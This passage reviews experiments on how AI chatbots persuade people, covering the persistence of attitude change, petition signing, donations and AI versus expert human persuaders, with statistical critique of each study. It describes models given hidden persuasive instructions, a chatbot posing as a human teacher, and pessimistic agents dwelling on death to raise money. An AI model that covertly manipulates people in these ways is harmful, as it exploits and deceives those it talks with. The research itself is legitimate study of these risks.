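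Lin and colleagues also assumed that the 16% who did not return had gone back to their original preference. Under this assumption, the coefficient fell to 0.25 (interval 0.17 to 0.33), so they concluded that at least a quarter of the effect had probably lasted. The assumption is cautious, but the ratings from the other 84% still contain the same random error.

The researchers ran the follow-up in the American experiment, where a lasting effect would be hardest to detect. If a third of the original effect remained, the groups would have differed by about 1 point on ratings with an SD of about 42. A third of the Canadian or Polish effect would have been more than 3 points, which a follow-up of similar size would have been much more likely to detect without the help of a model.

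## Policy attitudes one to eighteen weeks later

Chatbots change policy opinions more than they changed Americans' candidate preferences, leaving more change to measure later. The largest experiment of this kind, by Hackenburg and colleagues, also had a follow-up large enough to compare the assigned groups directly, without the regression that Lin and colleagues relied on.

### One month after talking with GPT-4o

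Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The 76,977 participants came from 42,357 Prolific accounts, so some people are counted more than once. Only the first experiment, with 29,560 participants, had a follow-up, which came one month later. Nearly all of these participants had two conversations. The first was about one of ten policy issues and used one of 13 models, though some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead. The second always used GPT-4o, and its issue came from a list of several hundred. Both conversations had control groups.

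The published attrition tables cover only the first session, but the follow-up sample sizes imply that about two thirds of participants returned, roughly 7,050 of 10,711 people for the first conversation and 19,070 of 28,549 for the second. For that many to return, the researchers must have invited all or nearly all of the original sample.

The persistence analysis included only people who had been assigned to GPT-4o and had answered both times. It compared the persuaded and control groups each time, adjusting for first ratings. The figures below are effects in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

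| | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.80 (8.03 to 9.57) | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.19) | 36% |
| Conversation, several hundred issues | 8.99 (8.42 to 9.55) | 3.75 (2.88 to 4.62) | 42% |
| Written message, ten issues | 6.05 (4.95 to 7.15) | 3.00 (1.51 to 4.50) | 50% |

The three later effects are much better evidence than the election study that a third or more of an effect lasts, because they all come from comparing the assigned groups and are clearly above zero.

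The gap between 36% and 42% probably means little. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives intervals of about 24% to 48% for the first figure and 32% to 52% for the second. The result for the broader list still shows that the persistence was not limited to ten hand-picked issues.

People who returned had been about as easy to persuade as everyone else. The immediate effect of the first conversation on them was 8.8 points, compared with 8.4 for GPT-4o in the full sample. The later opinions of those who didn't return are unknown. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the retained shares would be about 24% and 28%.

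The end of the first session may also have affected the follow-up results. The researchers showed participants their ratings from before and after the conversation and asked them to explain the difference in writing, which could have fixed the new opinion in memory. They then revealed that they were testing whether AI can persuade people and encouraged anyone who felt influenced to reflect on how and why, which could have undone some of the change. A political campaign would do neither, so the effects of its messages might last longer or fade sooner.

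### Whether the rankings would survive a month

Hackenburg and colleagues are best known for comparing models, instructions and training methods, all using immediate ratings. The only comparison they repeated after a month was between conversations with GPT-4o and its written messages. Conversations were 2.9 points more persuasive right after the session, but only about 0.1 points more persuasive a month later. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) presented the advantage of conversation as a potential shift in how influence may operate online.

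Conversation's lead over written messages shrank by 2.8 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2. If the lead had faded at the same rate as the conversation's own effect, it would have shrunk by 1.9 points, which is well within that interval. This evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that the effects of written messages last longer. But the experiment also doesn't support the claim that conversation is the better way to change minds for a month.

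The same could happen to the ranking of models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an immediate effect of 11.8 points, and xAI's Grok 3 had one of 9.1 points. If 36% of GPT-4o's effect lasted, Grok 3 would have the larger remaining effect if more than 47% of its own lasted. A difference of that size is quite possible, given how uncertain the retained share is even for a single model.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to rely on information, which may also make the effects last longer, as in Coppock's survey experiments. But those instructions made some models less accurate, and people who later discover that a claim was false may return to their old view. A fact-checking model judged 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims accurate when GPT-4o was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

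Testing this would take roughly 20 times as many participants as the immediate comparison, which helps explain why nobody has ranked 19 models this way. A difference that shrinks to 36% of its original size requires 7.7 times as many people to detect (1 ÷ 0.36²). Answers after a month are also noisier. In the first conversation, the standard error rose from 0.39 to 0.52 among the same people, which multiplies the required sample by 1.8. Since a third of participants don't return, researchers would also need to recruit 1.5 times as many.

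### Five weeks later, and the price of a persuaded voter

Smaller American experiments have also found effects about a month later. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and that the effects lasted one month.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a human advocate. They assigned 5,198 Americans to an unrelated video, a three-minute video of a teacher, or a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. In half of the conversations, the chatbot posed as a teacher named Nicole, which made no detectable difference either immediately or later.

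Five weeks later, 3,412 people (66%) answered again. The main outcome was the average answer to three questions about immigrants and college costs, each on a five-step scale. The chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 steps to 0.206, or from about 9 points to 5 on a 0–100 scale. The chatbot retained 57% of its effect and the video 56%. The later effects were again clearly above zero, and the chatbot and the video still had similar effects.

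The 57%, which looks much higher than Hackenburg and colleagues' figures, depends on the scoring method. Chen and colleagues also counted the share of people who expressed any support on each question. The chatbot raised this share by an average of 12.4 percentage points at first and 5.3 later, a retained share of 43%. The immediate effect also covers everyone who answered after the session, while the later one covers only those who returned, so the two groups differ somewhat.

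Chen and colleagues went on to ask what lasting persuasion would cost a campaign:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect

The researchers assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. To find out what a conversation costs, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot, first without payment and then for $1. They also used Prolific's prices, and compared all three with YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip.

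| | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage comes almost entirely from how Chen and colleagues adjusted the survey results to estimate effects in a real campaign. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but they applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the advertisement and made no reduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The experts also estimated the effect one day after viewing, but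 Chen and colleagues applied the reduction to the effect after five weeks, so they may have counted some of the fading twice.

The estimated cost per persuaded voter depends just as much on how long the effect lasts. The Prolific figure of $48 assumes that support for the tuition policy itself was about 5 points higher after five weeks, as Chen and colleagues report in their text. Their results table gives 6.9 points, which would lower the figure to $35. With the immediate effect of about 13 points, also from their text, it would be $18. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who newly supports a policy in a survey, not someone who votes differently.

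A low price also helps little if few people will talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 Meta users who saw the paid offer, 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Chen and colleagues concluded that campaigns can currently expand advertising much more easily than chatbot persuasion.

### Eighteen weeks in a shrinking sample

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed far fewer people, but for longer. In it, 632 Americans rated the idea of a legal market in kidneys from 1 to 9. Most then talked with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for the market using one of four approaches: benefits to society (utilitarian), moral duties (deontological), emotional appeals or a story (narrative). The control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The number of people who answered again was 499 (79%) after one week, 449 (71%)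 after seven weeks and 350 (55%) after eighteen weeks.

With the four chatbots combined, attitudes rose significantly more than in the control group right after the session and one week later. The difference was no longer significant at seven weeks (p = 0.20) or eighteen (p = 0.15). Yet the thesis's abstract describes the combined change as persisting at eighteen weeks. That conclusion comes from comparing the persuaded group's later ratings with its first ones, a rise from 3.95 to 4.27.

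Ratings in the control group fell by 0.04 steps over the same period, so the difference between the groups was 0.36 steps. The interval calculated from the reported test is about −0.13 to 0.85. The chatbots had initially raised ratings by a little over half a step, so the eighteen-week result is compatible with anything from no remaining effect to the full initial effect.

The abstract also says that only narrative arguments remained effective at seven weeks. This claim, too, is based on a separate before-and-after test for each type of argument. Changes in the table are divided by the standard deviation of individual changes.

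| Argument | People at 7 weeks | Change | p | People at 18 weeks | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 88 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Deontological | 91 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 70 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Emotional | 85 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Narrative | 89 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 68 | 0.24 | 0.055 |

At seven weeks, the changes in the two groups are nearly the same size, but only the narrative group's is significant, with a p-value just below 0.05. The test statistic is the change in the table multiplied by the square root of the number of people, so a result can lose significance when people drop out, even if the average change stays the same. If all 130 people in the utilitarian group had returned and their average change had still been 0.19, that result would also have been significant (p = 0.03). By eighteen weeks, the narrative group's change had grown slightly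 but was no longer significant, because the group had 21 fewer people.

We should expect this pattern if the type of argument makes no difference. Suppose that all four types have a true change of 0.20 and that 88 people return in each group. Each test then has about a 45% chance of reaching significance, and there is about an 87% chance that some of the four will be significant and others will not. A researcher who uses these tests to sort arguments into those that "lasted" and those that "faded" will therefore usually find some of each.

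Repeating the tests at every wave adds the opposite risk, a false positive. Four types of argument and three follow-ups make 12 tests. If no effect had lasted and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 46%. The true figure is somewhat lower because the waves share participants.

Claiming that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments requires testing the difference between them. Sheen tested whether change over time differed between the conditions, including the control group, and found no significant difference at any follow-up (p = 0.11, 0.77 and 0.45). The experiment therefore gives no good reason to prefer stories.

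A second study used GPT-4o and examined memory. Of its 867 participants, 678 returned after a week. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering its arguments accurately made no difference. This is some evidence against the idea that persuasion lasts because people retain the facts. However, Sheen measured memory a week after the conversation, so people may also have remembered it more vividly because it changed their minds.

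### Who comes back

Attrition sometimes changes only which people a result describes. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the participants who returned were on average about two years older than the original sample, and more of them were white (68% compared with 61%). This was true in every group, so it need not distort the comparison between groups.

Selective attrition is harder to detect when it depends on how people's opinions changed after the session. In a hypothetical study, stories and emotional appeals each move 100 people by 2 steps. In both groups, 50 people keep the change and 50 return to their old view, so the true retained share is 50%. Half of each group answers the follow-up. In the emotional-appeal group, 25 of the 50 respondents kept the change. In the story group, people who still hold the new view are more willing to answer, so 30 of the 50 respondents kept it. The measured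 retained share is therefore 50% for emotional appeals and 60% for stories.

The usual checks would miss this because the return rates are equal, and so are the immediate effects among those who returned. Coppock's remedy of computing the immediate and later effects for the same people therefore changes nothing. Researchers can still work out how wrong they might be by assuming first that everyone missing went back to their old view, and then that everyone missing kept the new one. The retained share could then be anywhere from 30% to 80% for stories and from 25% to 75% for emotional appeals.

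## Signing real petitions

Nearly all the outcomes so far have been answers to survey questions. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities instead counted signatures on real petitions, in two preregistered experiments in September 2025 and March 2026. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, released a preprint in April 2026 and published the work in the journal *PNAS* that October. In the preprint, they report large effects on signing and argue that a chatbot's effect on attitudes is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The evidence is strong for the effects on signing but mixed for the claim about attitudes and behaviour. The weakest evidence for that claim is the correlation that expresses it most directly.

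### From the conversation to the signature

Each participant was a UK adult recruited through Prolific, and went through the same steps:

1. They rated their support for a petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales.
2. They chatted with a language model for two to ten turns.
3. They rated the petition and the organisation again.
4. A pop-up window inside the survey let them sign the petition. To do so they entered their name and email address, which went to the petition's own website. The researchers did not store either.
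5. They could then direct money to the organisation or to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

Each experiment randomly assigned every participant to one of eight petitions. The causes included protecting trees, ending the suffering of mother pigs, opposing facial recognition and letting asylum seekers work. About a fifth of participants formed the control group and talked with the AI about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. The AI had hidden instructions to persuade everyone else to sign.

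The first experiment used five models and three kinds of instruction. One told the model to give information about the petition, another to give information about the organisation, and the third came at random from a pool of 200 prompts. The second experiment used four models and tested eight strategies for getting people to act:

- stirring empathy and moral outrage
- making a concrete plan for when and how to act
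- describing the participant as someone who acts on their values
- leading them through increasingly specific commitments
- having them imagine regretting that they did nothing
- giving facts about the issue
- giving evidence that individual actions make a difference
- letting the model choose freely among all of these

### How many more people signed

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, or about one extra signature for every eight conversations, and by 19.7 points in the second, or about one for every five. With samples this large, chance could account for no more than about 3 percentage points either way.

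Attrition can't explain the effects either. After assignment, 4.0% of participants dropped out of the first experiment and 2.9% out of the second. Even if all of them had been in the persuaded group and none would have signed, the effects would shrink by at most about 5 and 4 percentage points, leaving at least 7 and 15.

The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the strategies in the second experiment were better. The researchers also replaced two of the petitions and most of the models, and many participants had already been in the first experiment. If nobody took part twice in the same experiment, about 3,170 people were in both, nearly a third of the second sample. The researchers had told them the purpose of the first experiment when it ended.

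A more important limitation is that the 19.7 percentage points combine the effects of a persuasive conversation and a personal request to sign. The control group saw the same pop-up window, but nobody had spent several minutes encouraging them to sign. Some people who support a cause will sign when asked directly, without hearing any argument. A third group that received a one-sentence request to sign and then chatted about recycling would have shown how much of the effect came from being asked.

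### Donations, clicks and where the money went

The first experiment had three other behavioural outcomes. Participants received a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, chosen at random, and could donate any part of it. They could also do a repetitive clicking task that raised £0.03 per click for the organisation, up to £3. Finally, they could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell.

The conversations had smaller effects on these outcomes than on signing. One likely reason is that donating takes money from the participant and clicking is tedious. But redirecting the money cost participants nothing, so this can't be the whole explanation. The instructions probably mattered as well. All the persuasive models had been told to get the participant to sign the petition, so any effect on donations or clicks was a by-product, and a chatbot told to ask for money might have raised more.

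The sizes of donation and signing effects are also hard to compare. People either sign or don't, but they can donate any share of their bonus, so a rise of 5 percentage points in the average share donated doesn't mean that one more person in 20 donated.

Other research has found no effect on donations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants decide about a donation after discussing it with an AI adviser, with another person or not at all. Participants found the AI advisers more convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This doesn't contradict the petition experiments, because an adviser need not favour giving. When the aim was to raise money, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

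### Whether attitude change predicts signing

The preprint reports almost no relationship between the conversations' effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. The researchers estimated both effects for each condition, meaning each version of the conversation. If attitude ratings are a good stand-in for behaviour, the conditions that changed attitudes most should also have produced the most signatures. But the correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

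Thousands of people took part, but the correlations come from only 15 and eight data points. The usual method for putting an interval around a correlation (Fisher's transformation) gives these approximate results, which are not in the preprint:

| | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second experiment | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

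The first interval includes a correlation of 0.5, which would make attitude change a moderately useful guide to behaviour, and the second includes 0.75, which would make it a good one. Combining the two results gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data show no link, but a sizeable one is still possible. Even if the observed correlation was exactly zero, the researchers would have needed about 43 conditions to exclude a correlation as low as 0.3.

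Random error in the estimates makes the problem worse. With 6,400 persuaded participants spread over 15 conditions, each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people. Chance alone would then make the signing rates of equally effective conditions vary with an SD of up to 2.4 percentage points. Such error hides real relationships, by a factor that depends on how much of the variation in each measure is real:

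observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(real share for attitudes × real share for signing)

If the true effects on signing varied between conditions with an SD of 2 percentage points, about 41% of the observed variation would be real. If 50% of the observed variation in attitude effects were real, even a perfect correlation between the two would appear as 0.45 (the square root of 0.41 × 0.50). Measuring both outcomes in the same people also biases the correlation upward, because a condition that happened to get unusually agreeable participants would score high on both. The true correlation could therefore be higher or lower than the observed one.

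A convincing test would need dozens of conditions that differ widely in strength, with several hundred people in each. Adding conditions without adding people would not help much. The pool of 200 prompts can't provide this test because each prompt was used with only about 11 people, far too few to estimate its effect on signing.

The correlation compares versions of a conversation, not people, so even a correlation of exactly zero would not mean that opinions are irrelevant to signing. Someone who strongly supports a petition is surely more likely to sign it than someone who opposes it, and that can be true in every condition even if the conditions' average support and signing rates are unrelated. Attitude ratings would also still be useful for detecting persuasion, since the persuasive conversations raised both support and signing compared with the neutral chat. But ratings may not show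 which of several persuasive chatbots is best at getting people to act, and published rankings of models are nearly always based on ratings.

### What information did

The results for information are better evidence that attitudes and behaviour respond to different things. Conversations that focused on information changed attitudes most, as in the earlier research on 19 models, but had the least effect on petition signing. Greater self-reported learning was also associated with larger effects on attitudes but not on behaviour.

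This comparison is stronger evidence than the correlation because it uses large groups of people instead of a handful of averages. In the second experiment, about 2,000 people had a conversation based on one of the two information strategies, and about 6,000 had a conversation based on one of the other six. The difference between their signing rates would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers had also planned this analysis before the second experiment, whereas it was exploratory in the first.

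However, the preprint describes the differences among the eight strategies as small, so a campaign that chose facts over emotional appeals would lose some signatures but still get most of the effect. The abstract also states that all eight outperformed the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. That strategy is presumably the information prompt from the first experiment, since giving facts about the issue was itself one of the eight. The comparison would then be between two experiments with different models and partly different petitions, which is much weaker evidence than random assignment within one experiment.

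A likely reason for the pattern is that people who don't sign petitions often have no objection to the cause. They may not have got round to signing, or may doubt that one more name matters. Facts about facial recognition won't change that, but a direct appeal to act on one's values might. But if this is the reason, evidence about the impact of individual actions should also have worked well, because it addresses the doubt that signing achieves anything.

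### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political campaigns distinguish between persuasion, which wins over people who disagree or are undecided, and mobilisation, which gets supporters to act. For example, a canvasser who reminds a supporter of a housing plan to attend the council meeting has mobilised that person, even if their opinion hasn't changed.

In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose among those who had. The invented example below shows how this can make the two outcomes differ. Half of the participants support the petition at the start. One chatbot is good at changing minds, and the other is good at prompting action.

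| | Average rise in rating (steps) | Supporters who sign | Non-supporters who sign | Everyone who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 0 | 40% | 4% | 22% |
| Chatbot that changes minds | 0.6 | 44% | 10% | 27% |
| Chatbot that prompts action | 0.2 | 70% | 8% | 39% |

The first chatbot is three times as effective as the second at changing ratings, but it increases petition signing by only 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the second. A researcher who wanted to collect signatures but measured only attitudes would therefore choose the less effective chatbot.

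A ceiling effect could explain part of the real pattern, though. The researchers counted people as supporters if they rated the petition above 5 out of 7, so supporters' ratings could rise by one step at most. Attitude change would therefore have appeared mainly among non-supporters even if the conversation had increased everyone's support equally.

For the same reason, the ratings can't show that supporters signed without any change in attitude. A person who answered 7 both times may have signed because they came to care more about the issue or feel surer about it. Separate questions about importance and certainty could detect this. The line between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary, since a person who chose 5 already leaned towards the petition but counts as a non-supporter.

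The ceiling doesn't explain why signing rose among supporters. Because it did, the size of the effect depends on how many participants are supporters. In the invented example, the chatbot that prompts action raises signing by 17 percentage points when half of the participants are supporters, but would raise it by about 9 if only a fifth were. All the real petitions came from campaigning organisations and charities, and several concerned causes that few people oppose, such as child poverty or the care of disabled children. A petition to raise income tax would probably gain fewer signatures from the same conversation.

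### What a signature in a paid survey is worth

Signatures are less vulnerable to demand effects than ratings, because participants who sign must give their name and email address to a campaigning organisation, which may write to them for years. Some people who would happily have given a higher rating will refuse to sign for that reason.

Using a real petition only partly prevents participants from signing just to be agreeable. They signed within minutes of the conversation, in the same paid survey. They had also just rated their support for the petition a second time, so those who reported more support than before may have felt they ought to sign. Participants can also enter a false name or an email address they never check, so signing to be agreeable would have almost no consequences for them.

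Participants may sign to please the chatbot or to please the researchers, and the experiments can't separate the two motives. Someone who signs because it feels awkward to refuse a friendly chatbot has still given the campaign a signature, and a campaign's chatbot could exploit the same awkwardness. But people who sign because they think the researchers want them to would not have signed at home. The researchers could test whether participants are trying to please them by moving the request out of the survey, for example by having the organisation email both groups a week later without mentioning the study.

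Signing also takes little time. At the experiments' pay rate of about £12 an hour, a minute spent filling in the form is worth 20p. The preprint acknowledges that the behaviours it measured required little of participants, and calls for research on more consequential ones, such as vaccination, news consumption and diet. The smaller effects on donations and clicks give some reason to expect smaller effects on those behaviours too, although donating and clicking differed from signing in more than how much they required of participants.

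Participants were also paid to hold the conversation, so the effect of 19.7 percentage points applies to people who had already agreed to exchange several messages with a chatbot about a topic they did not choose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* raises this objection to survey experiments in general, because they measure how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation takes place.

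The preprint reports no later measurement, so it is not known whether the new signatories stayed interested in the cause, read the organisation's emails or signed anything else. This hardly matters for the petition itself, because a signature still counts even if the signatory's opinion has faded by the time of a later survey. A retained share also makes little sense for an act that people perform only once. But an organisation hoping to gain active members needs to know what the signatories do next, which can't be measured in a single session.

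## Expert persuaders, charity donations and a ten-month follow-up

Much of the team behind the petition experiments also compared AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In one experiment, participants could donate real money. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted all participants to measure how much of the effects remained.

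### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated a UK policy stance by answering three questions on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. There were ten stances, each with a stated drawback. One favoured a higher state pension age, even though this would keep more people in tough jobs until they are nearly 70. The participant then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the stance, and answered the same questions again. The researchers did not say whether the partner was a person or an AI. In the control conversation, participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

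AI raised agreement by 12.9 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Immediate effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour, about 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
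| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The margin of error is about 1.5 points on most of these figures and 2 points on the coached debaters' effect. The last column in the debaters' row doesn't quite match the other columns because it uses AI's effect in the second experiment alone, which was slightly larger.

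The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. The debaters included four world champions and voted on which stances everyone would argue. The best performers in every group except the random laypeople could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The tool raised the debaters' persuasive effect by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

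Typing speed strongly affected the result. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The contest therefore shows that AI wins in text chat, where it can write without limit, but not who would win face to face.

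The researchers attribute much of AI's lead to the number of checkable facts it can fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them. That can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' factual claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

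Dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's lead. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than out of the AI or control conversations. The researchers adjusted for this with Lee bounds, a worst-case method that trims the most or least favourable answers from the group that kept more people until the dropout rates match. The AI was still ahead after this adjustment.

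AI's advantage was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. The researchers note that a ceiling effect may partly explain this difference, in which case the overall averages also understate AI's lead.

People who initially opposed a stance had plenty of room to move toward it. Of those who talked with AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups who talked with human persuaders.

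### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of ratings. After the conversation, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to explain what individual donations achieve.

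Compared with the control conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the £1 bonus (about 21p per person), and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (about 7p). In an earlier version of the analysis, the effects were 17.2 points (interval 11.3 to 23.1) and 6.4 points (0.0 to 12.8). AI is well ahead in both versions, and the canvassers' effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

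The difference between the AI and canvasser effects is more informative than either effect alone. As in the petition experiments, nobody asked the control group for anything during the chat, so each effect combines persuasion with the effect of being asked. Comparing AI with the canvassers avoids this problem because both asked for donations to the same charity. Participants who wanted to please the researchers also had no obvious reason to give more after one conversation than after the other.

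In the earlier analysis, the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with AI than after talking with a canvasser, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p larger. The difference in gift size is harder to interpret because the two groups' donors are not the same kinds of people. For example, if AI persuaded some reluctant people to give small amounts, the comparison among donors would understate its effect.

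In the petition study, information about an issue changed attitudes more than it increased signatures. Here, an AI that relied on information raised a good deal of money, but the information was about what a donation does rather than the issue in general. We can't tell from participants' own ratings what worked. They rated the AI above the canvassers on seven possible mechanisms, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, although the researchers had told it to use only one of them. People who liked the conversation may have given it higher ratings on everything.

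The canvassers' task also differed greatly from their usual work. AppcoUK had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, whereas people here could give at most £1, which they had only just received. Skill at persuading people to make large gifts would hardly show up under that limit.

### Other experiments with donations

Researchers used charity appeals to study automated persuasion before modern chatbots existed. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, laid the groundwork for an automated persuader by collecting 1,017 conversations in which one online worker asked another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Of those asked, 54% donated.

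Some newer experiments measure how people allocate money. White, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, asked Americans to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as highly cost-effective. Participants made this choice before and after the conversation, which gave the experiment a precision that studies of behaviour usually lack. According to *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a later account of the experiment with 1,949 participants, a dialogue with AI raised donations to the foundation by 45.9% relative to the control group, and a single AI-written message raised them by 28.7%.

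These are relative increases, so they can't be compared directly with the 21.3 percentage points for Save the Children. If the control group gave the foundation 30 cents, the dialogue group would have given about 44. The choice also cost participants less, because the whole dollar went to charity either way. Someone who wanted to be agreeable could shift 15 cents from their favourite charity to the foundation without losing any money themselves.

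Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested short social media posts instead of conversations. Each participant saw six posts for six cancer charities and could divide a $0.10 bonus among the charities or keep it. Students and graduates trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts for the first experiment, and ordinary Americans competing for a $10 prize wrote them for the second.

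| | Participants | Share of bonus per AI post | Share of bonus per human post |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 658 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Second experiment | 642 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The differences are statistically significant but tiny, at most 0.3 of a cent per post. Every participant saw both kinds of post, and a cent given to one charity could not go to another. The experiments can therefore show which posts attracted more of the money, but not whether AI made people more generous overall.

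The donation experiments do offer a useful comparison with the petition study, in which the versions of a conversation that changed attitudes most were not clearly the ones that produced the most signatures. Caffier and colleagues also asked participants how persuasive they found each post. Across thousands of individual readings, these ratings correlated with donations at 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. These correlations are modest for two answers given on the same page, especially since some of the association must come from people who like a charity and therefore both rate its post highly and give to it.

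In Niu, Wang and colleagues' *AI helps until you say it does*, fundraising letters by AI and by people increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's policy experiment, by contrast, an AI label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone had already guessed that AI was involved. The Save the Children experiment didn't disclose its use of AI, so a charity that did might raise less. The story's point of view may also matter. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes experiments in which first-person stories worked better for AI fundraisers and third-person stories for human ones.

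### Giving more while liking the agent less

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o that were raising money for a wildlife charity. Four versions were optimistic, and four were pessimistic and instructed to dwell on loss and death. People who talked with a pessimistic version found it less trustworthy and less competent and felt less positive about the cause, yet they tended to give more.

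The evidence for the donation half of that finding is weak. The difference between optimistic and pessimistic agents had a p-value of about .05 (.053 when calculated from the published test statistic) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. The differences across all eight agents were not significant (p = .07). Genç and colleagues had predicted the opposite result before collecting the data. The charity was fictional and participants divided a virtual €10, so giving more cost them nothing.

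The lower liking for the cause is also open to question, because participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings about it were. Someone who has just heard about dying animals can feel worse about displaced wildlife without caring less about it. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have donated to relieve a bad mood, but they did not test this.

In this experiment, participants who trusted their agent more gave more, by about €1 for each step on the trust scale. But the less trusted version of the agent, if anything, raised more money, so a fundraiser could not have used the link between trust and donations across participants to predict which version would raise the most.

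### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers who had run the contest with debaters and canvassers invited all their participants to a new survey. It came a median of 10 months after the conversation for people in the first two attitude experiments, and 5 months for those in the third, which included the canvassers. The 2,782 people who responded answered the same three questions about each issue they had discussed.

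| | Immediate effect (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | about a quarter |

(The retained shares for AI and humans come from unrounded effects.) Most of the attitude change had faded by the follow-up, whether AI or humans had caused it. The retained share for AI is well below the 36–42% that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o after one month, which suggests that persuasion keeps fading after the first few weeks. But the models, issues and participants all differed, so the two results can't be combined into a single decay curve.

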